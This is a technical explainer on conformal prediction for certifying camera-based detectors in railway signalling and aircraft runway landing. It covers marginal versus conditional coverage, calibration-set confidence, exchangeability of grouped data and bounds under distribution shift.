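"On average" can refer to objects or to images, and the two rates can differ greatly. Suppose 90 images contain one object each and 10 contain ten objects each. A detector that covers every object in the first group and none in the second succeeds on 90% of images but covers only 90 of the 190 objects, or 47%. If success means covering every object in an image, a detector that misses only one object in each ten-object image also succeeds on 90% of images, but it covers 95% of objects.

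A per-object guarantee treats each object as a separate draw, although objects in the same photograph share its lighting, weather and camera angle. SeqCRC treats each image as a draw, so it requires independence only between images, and its loss can account for how objects in an image relate to one another. For LARD, counting objects or images gives the same total, because each image has exactly one annotated runway. However, the runway guarantee covers only detected runways, whereas SeqCRC's loss also penalizes images where no box remains.

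### The SeqCRC benchmark

Andéol and colleagues tested SeqCRC on MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects. They used 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing, with two detectors, DETR and YOLOv8. They acknowledge that the independence assumption may not hold, because the images came from the dataset's validation portion, which developers often use to choose between versions of a model.

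They tried every combination of their losses, prediction sets and rules for matching boxes to objects. The matching rule had a very large effect. The table compares the rules at a total error rate of 0.1. Each result uses the confidence loss based on the shortfall, the pixel-recall loss for location, multiplicative margins and the simple probability score for labels. Stretch is the average square root of the ratio of enlarged to original area.

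| Rule for matching an object to a box | DETR, stretch | DETR, labels per box | YOLOv8, stretch | YOLOv8, labels per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised IoU, an overlap measure | 27.64 | 47.99 | 19.16 | 35.05 |
| Smallest margin needed | 1.00 | 44.60 | 2.56 | 34.32 |
| Highest probability for the true label | 13.05 | 1.07 | 10.81 | 1.01 |
| Mixture of margin and label probability | 1.00 | 13.44 | 2.88 | 1.01 |

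Matching by margin pairs each object with the box that needs the least enlargement to cover it, even if that box has the wrong label, so the label sets become very large. Matching by label probability can pair an object with a distant box, which then needs a huge margin. Combining the two works better, but the remaining problem depends on the detector. DETR's boxes need almost no enlargement but carry 13 possible labels on average, while YOLOv8's carry about one label but must be enlarged to nearly three times their width and height.

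The paper's main summary makes DETR look better than this. It reports a stretch of 1.06 and label sets averaging 1.04 as the best results for a total error rate of 0.1, but the full tables show that these come from different combinations, and no DETR run at that rate achieved both. At a total error rate of 0.2, the mixture was below both figures, with a stretch of 1.00 and an average of 0.91 labels per box, which means that some boxes had no label.

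Stricter losses gave larger prediction sets, as in the railway study. With DETR, margin-based matching and additive margins, requiring full coverage of each object gave a stretch of 1.58, compared with 1.09 for pixel recall. Requiring at least as many boxes as objects left 26.4 boxes per image, compared with 18.9 when the loss was proportional to the shortfall. YOLOv8 kept only 10.7 boxes under the proportional loss, but they needed larger margins.

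The measured losses were below their targets or very close to them. For the mixture, the joint location and class loss was 0.094 for DETR and 0.092 for YOLOv8, against a limit of 0.1.

SeqCRC does not limit false detections, although for a landing system a confident box around a road could be as dangerous as a missed runway. In one test image, a detector labelled the moon a kite, and the method does not count this as an error. Precision can rise or fall as the system keeps more boxes, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's monotonicity condition. The paper reports that its repair for such losses generally fails for precision.

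The guarantee also treats the human annotations as correct. MS-COCO's annotators sometimes marked books one by one and sometimes as a block, and they marked one statue as a person. A detector that sensibly disagrees with such labels still incurs a loss. At low error rates, these disagreements can determine the margin for every object, so a certifier would want to know how consistently people labelled the calibration images.

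### From boxes to pixels

DEEL's researchers have also applied the method to image segmentation, which labels individual pixels and so suits objects that fill a rectangle poorly, such as a road. Mossina and colleagues give each pixel a set of labels containing the most probable one and any other whose probability exceeds a calibrated minimum. Requiring every set in an image to contain the true label made the sets nearly useless, because almost every pixel received almost every label. They obtained smaller sets by instead limiting the average share of pixels whose set omits the true label.

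| Dataset | Possible labels | Labels per pixel, α = 0.05 | Labels per pixel, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 19 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| ADE20K (general scenes) | 150 | 2.47 | 15.29 |
| LoveDA (aerial images) | 7 | 4.07 | 6.35 |

On street scenes, the model already met the 5% limit without extra labels. On aerial images, meeting a 1% limit required sets that kept, on average, more than six of the seven labels per pixel. Even the street-scene result leaves a safety gap, because a distant pedestrian may fill a thousandth of the image, and missing that person completely adds only 0.001 to the loss. Mossina and colleagues suggest restricting the guarantee to priority classes such as pedestrians and cyclists.

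In *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) instead put a margin around the predicted outline of an object. Their program grows the outline one step at a time, and the score is the number of steps needed to cover a chosen share of the true object. The method needs only the outline, so it works with a supplier's model that does not reveal its probabilities. They compared it with lowering the model's probability threshold on images of polyps (growths in the colon). The table shows how many times larger the marked area became. The figures for the outline method are averages over 36 random splits of the data.

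| Target share of images | Share of each polyp to cover | Growing the outline | Lowering the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.78 | 8.95 |
| 95% | 90% | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| 95% | 99% | 4.14 | 15.19 |

The two methods are about equal when a tenth of the polyp may remain uncovered. To cover 99% of it, the threshold has to be so low that the predicted region also includes large areas of background. Growing the outline avoids this, but if the model misses a separate part of the object, the margin has to be wide enough to reach it. In both cases, raising the target from 90% to 95% of images greatly increased the area. The runway study could not show such an increase because it used a single target of 70%.

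*Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) reports tighter outlines than Mossina and Friedrich's method at the required coverage, but it needs the segmentation model's probabilities and image features from a separate pre-trained vision model. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025), another DEEL paper, addresses pixels that a model wrongly assigns to an object, which the outline method does not penalize.

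## What does the promised probability average over?

A safety file for the railway camera might state that the enlarged boxes have 90% coverage. An assessor could read this in three ways:

- The method covers 90% of signals on average, over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected and all the signals the camera might meet.
- The margin calculated from the one calibration set in hand covers 90% of future signals.
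- The margin covers 90% of signals in a particular condition, such as at night, or even for each individual image.

Split conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage, called **marginal coverage**. Coverage for a particular calibration set, condition or input is called **conditional coverage** and can be much lower.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain how to check the marginal guarantee by simulation. Each repetition draws a new calibration set, computes a new margin and tests it on one new case. They did this 500 times for a robot that locates two targets with noisy sensors, aiming for 95% coverage. The margins covered 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. With only 500 repetitions, chance could explain these small differences from 95%. But a manufacturer calibrates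 once and installs the same margin on every train, so an unlucky calibration set affects the whole fleet.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The 19 errors in the earlier example gave a margin of 15 pixels. Another 19 images might have given 10 or 25, and each margin would cover a different share of future signals. Nobody can observe that share directly, but its distribution follows from the ranks of the scores, just as the marginal guarantee does.

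Let F(s) be the share of all future cases with a score of at most s, so that a margin q covers a share F(q) of them. Suppose the calibration scores are independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones, with no ties. Their F values then behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score has a 30% chance of being among the lowest 30% of all scores, for example. F keeps the scores in order, so the coverage of q, the k-th smallest score, is the k-th smallest of these n numbers. It lies close to a value c when k − 1 of the numbers fall below c, one falls near it and n − k fall above it. The probability density at c is therefore proportional to

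cᵏ⁻¹ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean, k/(n + 1), is the marginal coverage. Its standard deviation is about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). With α = 0.1 and n = 100, k is 91, the mean is about 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. With n = 1,000, the standard deviation falls to about 0.009, so cutting it to a third takes roughly ten times as much data.

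A margin covers less than a share c of future cases when at least k of the n numbers fall below c. For the margin based on 19 errors, the probability that at least 18 of the 19 numbers fall below 0.8 is about 8%. About one calibration set in twelve would therefore give a margin that misses more than a fifth of future signals, even though the marginal guarantee is 90%. Ties can only raise the coverage, so the Beta distribution then gives a cautious estimate of it.

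In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) tested the method on 4,601 emails, some of them spam, with a target error rate of 5%. He ran the experiment on eight random splits of the data, each with 999 emails for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The measured error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. The calibration and test sets contributed about equally to this spread because they were almost the same size.

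The Beta distribution requires independent data, whereas the marginal guarantee requires only exchangeability. If only 20 images exist, and the engineers shuffle them and calibrate on 19, the margin has a 90% chance of covering the last one because the images are exchangeable. But the 19 calibration images determine which one is left, so coverage for any particular calibration set is either 100% or zero.

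### Coverage with a stated confidence

Engineers can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a larger score as the margin. Vovk's method adds a second probability, δ, which is the chance they accept that the calibration set gives a margin that covers too few future cases. If δ is 0.05, the engineers can claim 95% confidence that the margin covers at least 90% of future cases.

With 100 calibration examples, each of the 100 random numbers has a 90% chance of falling below 0.9. The probability that at least 95 of them do is 5.8%, which is slightly too high. The probability for at least 96 is 2.4%, so the engineers should use the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. The table gives the corresponding figures for other calibration sets, all with a target of 90%.

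| Calibration examples | Usual rank | Standard deviation of coverage (percentage points) | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed | Rank for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 | 77% | None |
| 100 | 91 | 3.0 | 85% | 96 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.9 | 88% | 916 |

With 19 examples, even a margin equal to the largest error is not safe enough, because it has a 13.5% chance of covering less than 90% of future cases. The engineers would need at least 29 examples.

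Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which runs the ordinary method at an error rate of

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

He calls the formula somewhat crude. With 1,000 examples, it leads to the 940th score, while the exact calculation allows the 916th. With 100 examples, it gives a negative error rate, so it can't be used. The exact calculation is easy on a computer, so there is little reason to use the formula in a safety file.

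Statisticians have known this kind of guarantee since the 1940s as a tolerance region, and Vovk shows that his results follow from that older theory. The 2020 bound on aircraft braking distances has the same form, with δ set at one in a billion. If the shift is the largest of the 181,000 calibration errors, the Beta distribution bounds the error rate at about 1.1 in 10,000 at the same δ. This is tighter than the 4 in 10,000 that Ducoffe and her co-authors proved, but about 20 times the bound of 1 in 181,001 that holds on average.

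Other forms of conformal prediction are harder to assess in this way. For full conformal prediction, the version without a data split, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score that makes coverage zero for nearly a fraction α of calibration sets. Ordinary scores may behave well, but this contrived one rules out a general guarantee. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) examines the same question for other methods beyond the split version. For a frozen system, split conformal prediction has the advantage that the Beta distribution applies whatever the score.

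### A proposal for small aerospace datasets

Small calibration sets are common in aircraft design, where each data point may require an expensive simulation or experiment. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) considers surrogate models that predict, for example, the probability of structural failure. An engineer may want a separate margin for each region of the aircraft, but some regions have very few data points even when the whole dataset is large.

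They illustrate the problem with simulated errors, which are the absolute values of draws from a bell curve. With 100 calibration points and a target of 90%, about 46% of the margins covered less than 90% of cases, and about 10% covered less than 86%. In their proposal, the user sets a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and a program finds the rank that achieves both. For large calibration sets, the result is almost the same as the ordinary method's.

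The guarantee has the same form as the one Vovk proved in 2012, though the paper presents it as new. The paper's more useful contributions are software that works with MAPIE and a way to use the same calculation to find other quantities. An assessor can work out the minimum coverage of an already calibrated margin, or an engineer can work out how many examples to collect.

The extra confidence makes the intervals wider. For errors like those in the simulation, moving from the 91st to the 96th of 100 scores widens the margin by about 19%. With 1,000 scores, the increase is about 5%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence if the intervals are too wide to be useful. Engineers have to choose both figures before they look at the calibration errors, as they do with the error rate in the ordinary method.

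### Coverage by day and by night

Even a margin with exactly 90% coverage can perform badly in some conditions. Suppose the camera meets 90% of its signals by day and 10% at night, and the margin covers 94% of the daytime signals but only 54% of the night-time ones. Its overall coverage is

0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 54% = 90%.

The file would be correct even though the boxes cut off nearly half of all signals at night. Night-time signals make up a tenth of the total but 46% of the misses. Adding more calibration images in the same proportions would not help, because it would only bring the overall coverage closer to 90%.

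Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example. A doctor predicts how far each patient's blood pressure will fall, using intervals with 95% marginal coverage, which is an average over all patients. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%.

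Vovk's email experiment shows the effect on real data. At a target error rate of 5%, the prediction sets missed the true label for 3.64% of legitimate messages and 9.06% of spam, averaged over the eight divisions. The error rate also varied with the content of the messages, from 6.70% for those with few dollar signs to 2.86% for those with many.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

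A certifier might ask for 90% coverage on every possible image, including every night-time image. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, and Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved a closely related result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. When inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α. When the answer is a label, the prediction set must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. With ten signal types and a target of 90%, the set would contain at least nine on average.

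Because the same input never occurs twice, a method that guarantees coverage at every input must include each possible answer in its set with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose a second world is identical to the real one except that a tiny share ε of cases have input x and answer y, where x is any input and y is any answer, however absurd. In that world, x always comes with y, so the method must include y in its set for x with probability at least 1 − α. But n calibration examples will contain one of the added cases with probability at most nε. If ε is small enough, the data from the two worlds almost always look the same, so the method must include y almost as often in the real world. This holds for any ε above zero, so the real-world probability must also be at least 1 − α.

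The result holds for every continuous distribution of inputs, including very regular ones. A method cannot give narrow intervals for well-behaved data and reserve infinite ones for difficult data, because no finite sample can rule out a hidden exception at x. The difficulty remains in practice for digital cameras, which can produce only finitely many images, but so many that the same one almost never recurs.

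Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would be achievable: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. An easy way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be 0.5% of the population and so at most 5% of the group. The researchers proved that essentially no method can meet the requirement with shorter intervals on average. The requirement applies even to groups that nobody would think to define, such as one made up of the inputs where most of the misses occur.

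Engineers can avoid these results by making assumptions. Lei and Wasserman show that if the data vary smoothly enough, coverage at each input can approach the target as the amount of data grows. But the certifier would have to accept that assumption, and would still not know how close the coverage was for the dataset in the file. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still describes the impossibility as a fundamental limit, and notes that many researchers are working on guarantees stronger than marginal coverage.

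### Calibrating by group

Engineers can guarantee coverage for groups they define in advance, because each group recurs in the data. They sort the calibration images into day and night and apply the conformal rule to each group separately. The rank argument then holds within each group, so both have at least 90% marginal coverage. In the earlier example, the night margin would grow and the day margin would shrink. The system also needs a way to identify a new image's group, such as a clock or a light sensor.

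When groups are based on the true label, a new case's group is unknown, so the method tries each possible label in turn and compares its score with the scores of the calibration examples that have that label. When Vovk did this with the emails, the error rates became 5.10% for legitimate messages and 5.15% for spam.

Each group needs enough calibration examples. With α = 0.01, the method has no finite limit for a signal type with fewer than 99 calibration examples, so it includes that type in every prediction set. Vovk advises having at least about 100 examples per group. Two lighting conditions, three kinds of weather and three distances make 18 groups, and the rarest, such as distant signals in fog at night, may be the ones that matter most. Engineers may have to collect images for these groups deliberately.

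Groups can also overlap. If the engineers want separate guarantees for night and for rain, a signal seen on a rainy night belongs to both. Barber and colleagues describe a method that calculates a margin for each group, at a slightly stricter rank than usual, and uses the largest margin among the groups the case belongs to. The intervals stay reasonably narrow if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data.

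Another partial remedy is to use scores that adapt to difficulty, as in locally scaled intervals and conformalized quantile regression. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that if scores have similar distributions in all groups, ordinary split conformal prediction already comes close to equal coverage. A good adaptive score makes the distributions more alike, for example by dividing large night-time errors by a large expected error. Andéol and colleagues suggest using uncertainty estimates from other methods for the same purpose, so that boxes become much larger for uncertain detections and stay the same for confident ones.

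On their own, adaptive scores guarantee only marginal coverage. They also depend on training data from the difficult conditions, since a model trained on few night-time images cannot reliably predict its errors at night. Engineers can combine the two remedies by using an adaptive score and calibrating it separately for the most important groups.

### Which coverage supports which claim

Marginal coverage supports claims about a procedure repeated many times. A gas supplier that calibrates separate margins for hundreds of customers could reasonably rely on it, because lucky and unlucky calibration sets would largely cancel out. It is weaker evidence for a single product that is calibrated once and then frozen, because the certifier needs a coverage guarantee for that particular calibration set, with a stated confidence.

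Many of the studies use repeated random splits, which can be misleading on this point. The average coverage over 20 splits is evidence for the marginal guarantee, but each split produces its own margin, and the product will use only one. The spread in coverage between splits is more informative, although the splits share data and each test set adds random variation. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for the coverage measured on the test set.

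To claim that the camera works at night, engineers need a night-time calibration set and a stated confidence level. Suppose they have 900 independent daytime examples and 100 night-time ones, and want 95% confidence that both margins reach 90% coverage. They can allow each margin a 2.5% chance of falling short. They would then set the day margin at the 828th smallest of the 900 scores and the night margin at the 96th smallest of the 100. The ordinary rule would use the 811th and the 91st.

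None of these calculations gives a driver or an accident investigator the probability that a particular box enclosed its signal. Even if the margin has exactly 90% coverage at night, fog or glare in one image may have made a miss much more likely than in the rest of its group. To estimate the probability for that image, the engineers would need an assumption about how the errors vary within the group, and evidence that it holds.

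## When does industrial data meet the exchangeability assumption?

The day and night margins in the last calculation relied on 1,000 independent images. Frames taken from a few dozen train videos are not independent, and may not meet the weaker condition of exchangeability.

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the calibration cases, each an image with its true answer, and Zₙ₊₁ the new case. They are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n + 1,

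(Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) have the same joint distribution.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product and the order of the factors doesn't matter. Exchangeable data can still be dependent. Suppose a manufacturer picks a camera at random and takes all n + 1 images with it. If the camera is slightly out of focus, all the errors tend to be large, so large calibration errors make a large new error more likely. The images are dependent, but every order is still equally likely, and the margin is valid for that camera. If the new image comes from a different camera, the images are no longer exchangeable.

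Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantees, but the Beta distribution of coverage and the theorem behind the sequential calibration method SeqCRC require independence. In their railway study, Andéol and colleagues note that methods based on concentration inequalities, such as the bound on braking distances, also require independent data. Exchangeability and independence need to hold for the calibration data and the cases met in use, but not for the training data.

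### Frames from 41 railway lines

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a thousand of them might show only twenty signals. The railway videos last about an hour and a half and gave 83 frames each, an average of one every 65 seconds. But detections need only be five seconds apart, so the same signal can still appear more than once. At 100 km/h a train covers 139 metres in five seconds, so a signal visible from 300 metres away could appear in two or three frames. If the train stops at a red signal, that signal could appear in many more.

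Wider spacing would not remove what frames from one video share, such as the camera, the weather and the types of signal on the line. If rain blurs the view, errors are likely to be larger on all the frames from that journey.

Whether this invalidates the margin depends on where the new image comes from. If the engineers choose the calibration set by shuffling all 3,414 images, any remaining image is exchangeable with the calibration images, however alike the frames are, because the shuffle makes every order equally likely. Coverage on the remaining images will be close to the target even if the margin would fail on images from a 42nd line.

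Andéol and colleagues do not report keeping each line's images together when they divided the dataset. If they divided it at random, images from nearly every line would be in both parts, and the coverage they measured would be evidence about new images from lines already in the dataset.

If the camera has to work on a new line, the independent units are the 41 lines. To get a guarantee for a whole line, the engineers can give each line a single score, such as the smallest margin that encloses every detected signal on it. If the new line is exchangeable with the 41, the conformal rule takes the score in position ⌈42(1 − α)⌉. For α = 0.10, this is the 38th of 41. The smallest error rate with a finite margin is

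1/42 ≈ 2.4%,

and the margin is then the one needed on the worst line. Someone who treated all 3,508 marked signals as independent, and assumed that the detector had found them all, would put the minimum at about 0.03%.

Reaching the 2.4% minimum requires using every line for calibration, which leaves none for testing or fine-tuning. The experiments with fine-tuned detectors used 1,000 of the 3,414 images for calibration. The same share of the lines would be 12, which would raise the minimum to 1/13, or 7.7%.

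The number 41 is also slightly too high, since a few of the lines share track. All the videos came from one YouTube channel, so they are not a random sample of the French network. With one video per line, nobody can tell from these data whether large errors are due to the line or to the weather that day.

### Methods for grouped data

Statisticians have adapted conformal prediction to data that come in groups. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) considers cases such as a medical database with several observations of each patient. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) replaces ordinary exchangeability with the conditions that the groups are exchangeable with one another and that the cases within each group are too. Pupils sampled from randomly chosen classrooms meet both conditions,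 even though pupils in the same class may resemble one another.

Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), gives each group the same total weight. With K calibration groups, each group receives 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its cases, and an infinite error receives the last 1/(K + 1). The margin is the smallest T for which

(1/(K + 1)) × Σ (share of group k's scores that are at most T) ≥ 1 − α,

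where the sum runs over the K groups. With 41 lines and α = 0.10, the margin has to cover 92.2% of signals on the average calibration line. The infinite error has a weight of 1/42, so the minimum error rate is again 2.4%.

This guarantee concerns one signal picked at random on a new line, so it would still hold if the margin failed on every signal of one line in ten and worked everywhere else. Giving each line a single score, as above, limits how often the margin misses at least one detected signal on a line, but makes the margin wider.

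Lee and colleagues compared HCP with three methods from Dunn and colleagues on simulated data, with a target of 80%. Errors were correlated within each group. The table shows averages over 500 trials.

| Method | Coverage, 10 groups of 2 (%) | Width | Coverage, 50 groups of 5 (%) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5 | 5.42 | 81.3 | 3.84 |
| Pooling the groups | 76.6 | 4.36 | 79.5 | 3.69 |
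| Double conformal | 89.4 | 5.75 | 96.3 | 6.34 |
| One random case per group | 81.8 | 4.82 | 80.5 | 3.85 |

Pooling weights the groups equally but leaves out the infinite error, so its coverage can fall below the target. Lee and colleagues proved that the shortfall is at most (1 − α)/(K + 1), or 2.1 percentage points for 41 lines and a 90% target. Double conformal calibrates within each group and then across groups, each time at half the error rate, which makes its intervals unnecessarily wide. Using one random case per group restores ordinary exchangeability, but the margin then depends heavily on which cases are drawn. Averaging over many draws gives nearly the same result as HCP.

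Older statistical models for grouped data also account for differences between groups, but *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that they typically assume a particular form for the distributions between and within groups. HCP avoids that assumption, but it can't make up for having few groups. A railway company that wants a lower error rate on new lines needs to film more lines, because more footage of the same 41 would not help.

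### Simulated runways and real ones

In the runway study, the calibration data mix simulated and real images. In their slides, Zouzou and colleagues assume that no image depends on another and that the calibration and test images have the same distribution. They calibrated the margins on 80% of the mixed test set and evaluated them on the rest.

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) divides those images into 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 airports and 103 real images of 38 runways at 36 airports. These add up to 2,324, nine more than the stated total of 2,315, but about 4.4% of the images are real under either total. A random division would leave about 20 real images for evaluation.

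The overall coverage therefore depends almost entirely on the synthetic images. Margins that covered 73.3% of them and none of the real images would still meet the 70% target. Nothing suggests that the margins did this badly on real images, but the published coverage could not rule it out.

The synthetic and real images differ in ways that could affect a detector's errors. The synthetic images come from Google Earth Studio, which combines satellite photographs by an undisclosed process that Ducoffe and colleagues warn may introduce biases. Runways tend to appear further towards the bottom right in the real images, which usually come from a cockpit camera. People marked the runway corners by hand in the real images, while a program calculated them from coordinates in the synthetic images.

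The synthetic images are also grouped, with about 28 of each runway. A random split would put images of nearly every runway in both the calibration and evaluation sets, as with the railway lines. Ducoffe and colleagues recognised this kind of problem in training, where they avoided taking thousands of images per runway because the images would be too similar.

The simplest way to get a guarantee about real landings is to calibrate only on real images. If the new landing is at a new airport, calibrating on the 36 airports with real images can guarantee an error rate of 1/37 at best, or 2.7%. Using separate margins for the four sides of the box, as the study does, would raise this to 4/37, or 10.8%. The synthetic images would still be useful for training and for choosing a score.

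*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the dataset to about 110,000 synthetic images from five sources, including two flight simulators. It puts half the airports in the training set and half in the test set, so no runway appears in both. Engineers would have to divide the test airports again to keep calibration and evaluation data separate.

Using more simulators adds variety but does not make the images exchangeable with real ones. Bougacha and colleagues agree with earlier work that simulated data alone are inadequate for validating such systems in complex airport environments. They also say that the first dataset included unrealistic approaches. For the new one, they draw the aircraft's position and angle evenly from the permitted ranges, whereas real aircraft probably spend most of their time near the intended path. Their generator can also import recorded flight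 paths, which would correct the positions but not the images' appearance.

### Choosing settings on the calibration images

Engineers can also break exchangeability after collecting suitable data, if they use the same calibration images to choose a detector or confidence threshold and to set the margin. Suppose they aim for 90% coverage, try ten equally good thresholds with unrelated errors, and keep the one with the smallest margin. By a rough calculation, average coverage would fall to about 88.5% with 1,000 calibration images and about 85% with 100. The real loss would usually be smaller, because thresholds for a single detector give related errors.

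SeqCRC avoids this loss for the settings it calibrates, but its benchmark also uses settings that it does not calibrate. Andéol and colleagues discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.001. They fixed this threshold without looking at the data, so the guarantee still holds. They chose the relative weight of position and label in their mixed matching rule after preliminary experiments, and the guarantee survives that choice only if those experiments used other images.

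### When the system changes what it sees

A detector that only advises a driver may have little effect on the next image. In a landing system that steers the aircraft, an error on one image can move the aircraft off its path, so the next image shows the runway from an unusual angle. Calibration images from flights by human pilots may contain few such views. Forecasts can also affect later data. If a gas supplier underestimates a customer's demand and delivers too little, the shortage may change how much the customer uses the following week.

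Engineers can treat each complete flight as one case and use the largest error during the flight as its score. The frames within a flight may then depend on one another in any way, as long as the flights are exchangeable. But the calibration flights must use the system in its final form, including the margin. If a new margin changes how the aircraft flies, the earlier flights no longer represent future ones. One way to avoid this is to set the margin first and then use new flights to test whether it is large enough.

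### Testing for exchangeability

The most direct test is to leave out one line at a time, calibrate on the other 40 and measure coverage on the line left out. If a line has 83 independent signals and the true coverage is 90%, chance alone would give its measured coverage a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points. Several lines with coverage near 70% would show that the images are not exchangeable across lines. Engineers can do the same with airports, or calibrate on synthetic runways and test on real ones.

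A conformal test martingale checks whether the order of the data matters. For each labelled case as it arrives, a program calculates p, the share of errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one, and breaks ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program bets against this, starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it after each case by, for example,

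1/(2√p).

This factor averages exactly 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so the bet is fair. A run of large errors gives small p-values and makes the capital grow. Starting from 1, three cases in a row with p = 0.01 would each multiply the capital by 5, bringing it to 125. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

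The program needs the cases in their original order, because shuffling them removes the pattern it is meant to detect. It also needs the true labels, which a train in service does not normally have. A version that tracks only image brightness would need no labels, but could miss a change in the detector's errors.

Data can violate exchangeability without triggering an alarm. The bet above detects errors that become unusually large but would be slow to detect errors that become unusually small, and any bet can miss patterns it was not designed to detect. A small sample may also contain no example of the problem. If 41 independent lines all pass a check, the share of lines that would fail it could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

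Engineers have to justify exchangeability by how they collected the data, because no test on past data can show that the next line is exchangeable with the earlier ones. If they draw lines at random from a list of the whole network, another line drawn at random from that list is exchangeable with them, provided they film all the lines under comparable conditions. This argument does not cover lines missing from the list or a season when nobody filmed.

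## What happens to the guarantee when conditions change?

Suppose the engineers film their railway lines in summer and the trains still use the same margin in November. The detector's errors grow in the weaker light, but the margin stays at 15 pixels because split conformal prediction doesn't adjust it to the new images. This difference between the conditions during calibration and during use is called a **distribution shift**. The 90% guarantee no longer applies, but a weaker guarantee holds if the size of the shift can be bounded.

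### How far coverage can fall

A common measure of a shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let δ now stand for this distance, and no longer for the risk of an unlucky calibration set. If the new case is independent of the calibration data,

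P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − δ.

Once calibration has fixed the margin, "the enlarged box contains the signal" is an event, so its probability in use is at most δ lower than under the calibration conditions. Averaging over calibration sets proves the bound.

With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, coverage can fall from 90% to 85%. This happens if one signal in twenty changes from a kind the margin covers to a kind it misses. The possible loss is five percentage points whatever the target, so it matters most for strict targets. At α = 0.01, the error rate could rise to 6%, six times what the user accepted. At α = 0.001, it could rise to 5.1%, or 51 times the accepted rate.

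Engineers who know that δ is at most 0.05 can still guarantee 90% coverage by calibrating at an error rate of α − δ, here 0.05. In the example with 19 errors, this raises the margin from 15 to 30 pixels. If δ is as large as α, no finite margin can guarantee that coverage.

The loss is milder if the calibration data cover all the conditions the system will meet in use, and only a share ε comes from other conditions. The misses in use are then part of the misses in calibration, so the error rate in use is at most α/(1 − ε). If 5% of the calibration images come from sidings that the trains no longer use, an error rate of 10% can rise to 10.5% at most. If a train runs only at night and 90% of its calibration images were taken in daytime, the formula gives no guarantee, because the upper limit is 100%.

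In practice nobody knows δ. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that coverage is affected only by a change in the errors, which can be much smaller than the change in the data. New concrete sleepers would alter every image of a railway line, which could put δ close to 1 for the images. If the detector ignores sleepers, its errors stay the same and so does the coverage. But measuring a change in the errors requires labelled images from the new conditions, and engineers who have enough of those can recalibrate instead.

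A shift between regions can greatly reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues predicted the change in each US county's Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020, using data from only the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone. At a 90% target, the ordinary method covered 74.3% of the other 1,957 counties.

### A bound for mixed calibration data

The simple bound treats the calibration set as a sample from one distribution. Barber and colleagues proved another for data in which every case may come from a different distribution. The engineers give each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases that they expect to resemble the new one. The margin is the smallest q for which the errors up to q carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. An infinite error, standing for the new case, has a weight of 1. Then

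P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all n + 1 errors changes, in total variation distance, when calibration case i and the new case swap places. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most 2δᵢ − δᵢ², where δᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two cases.

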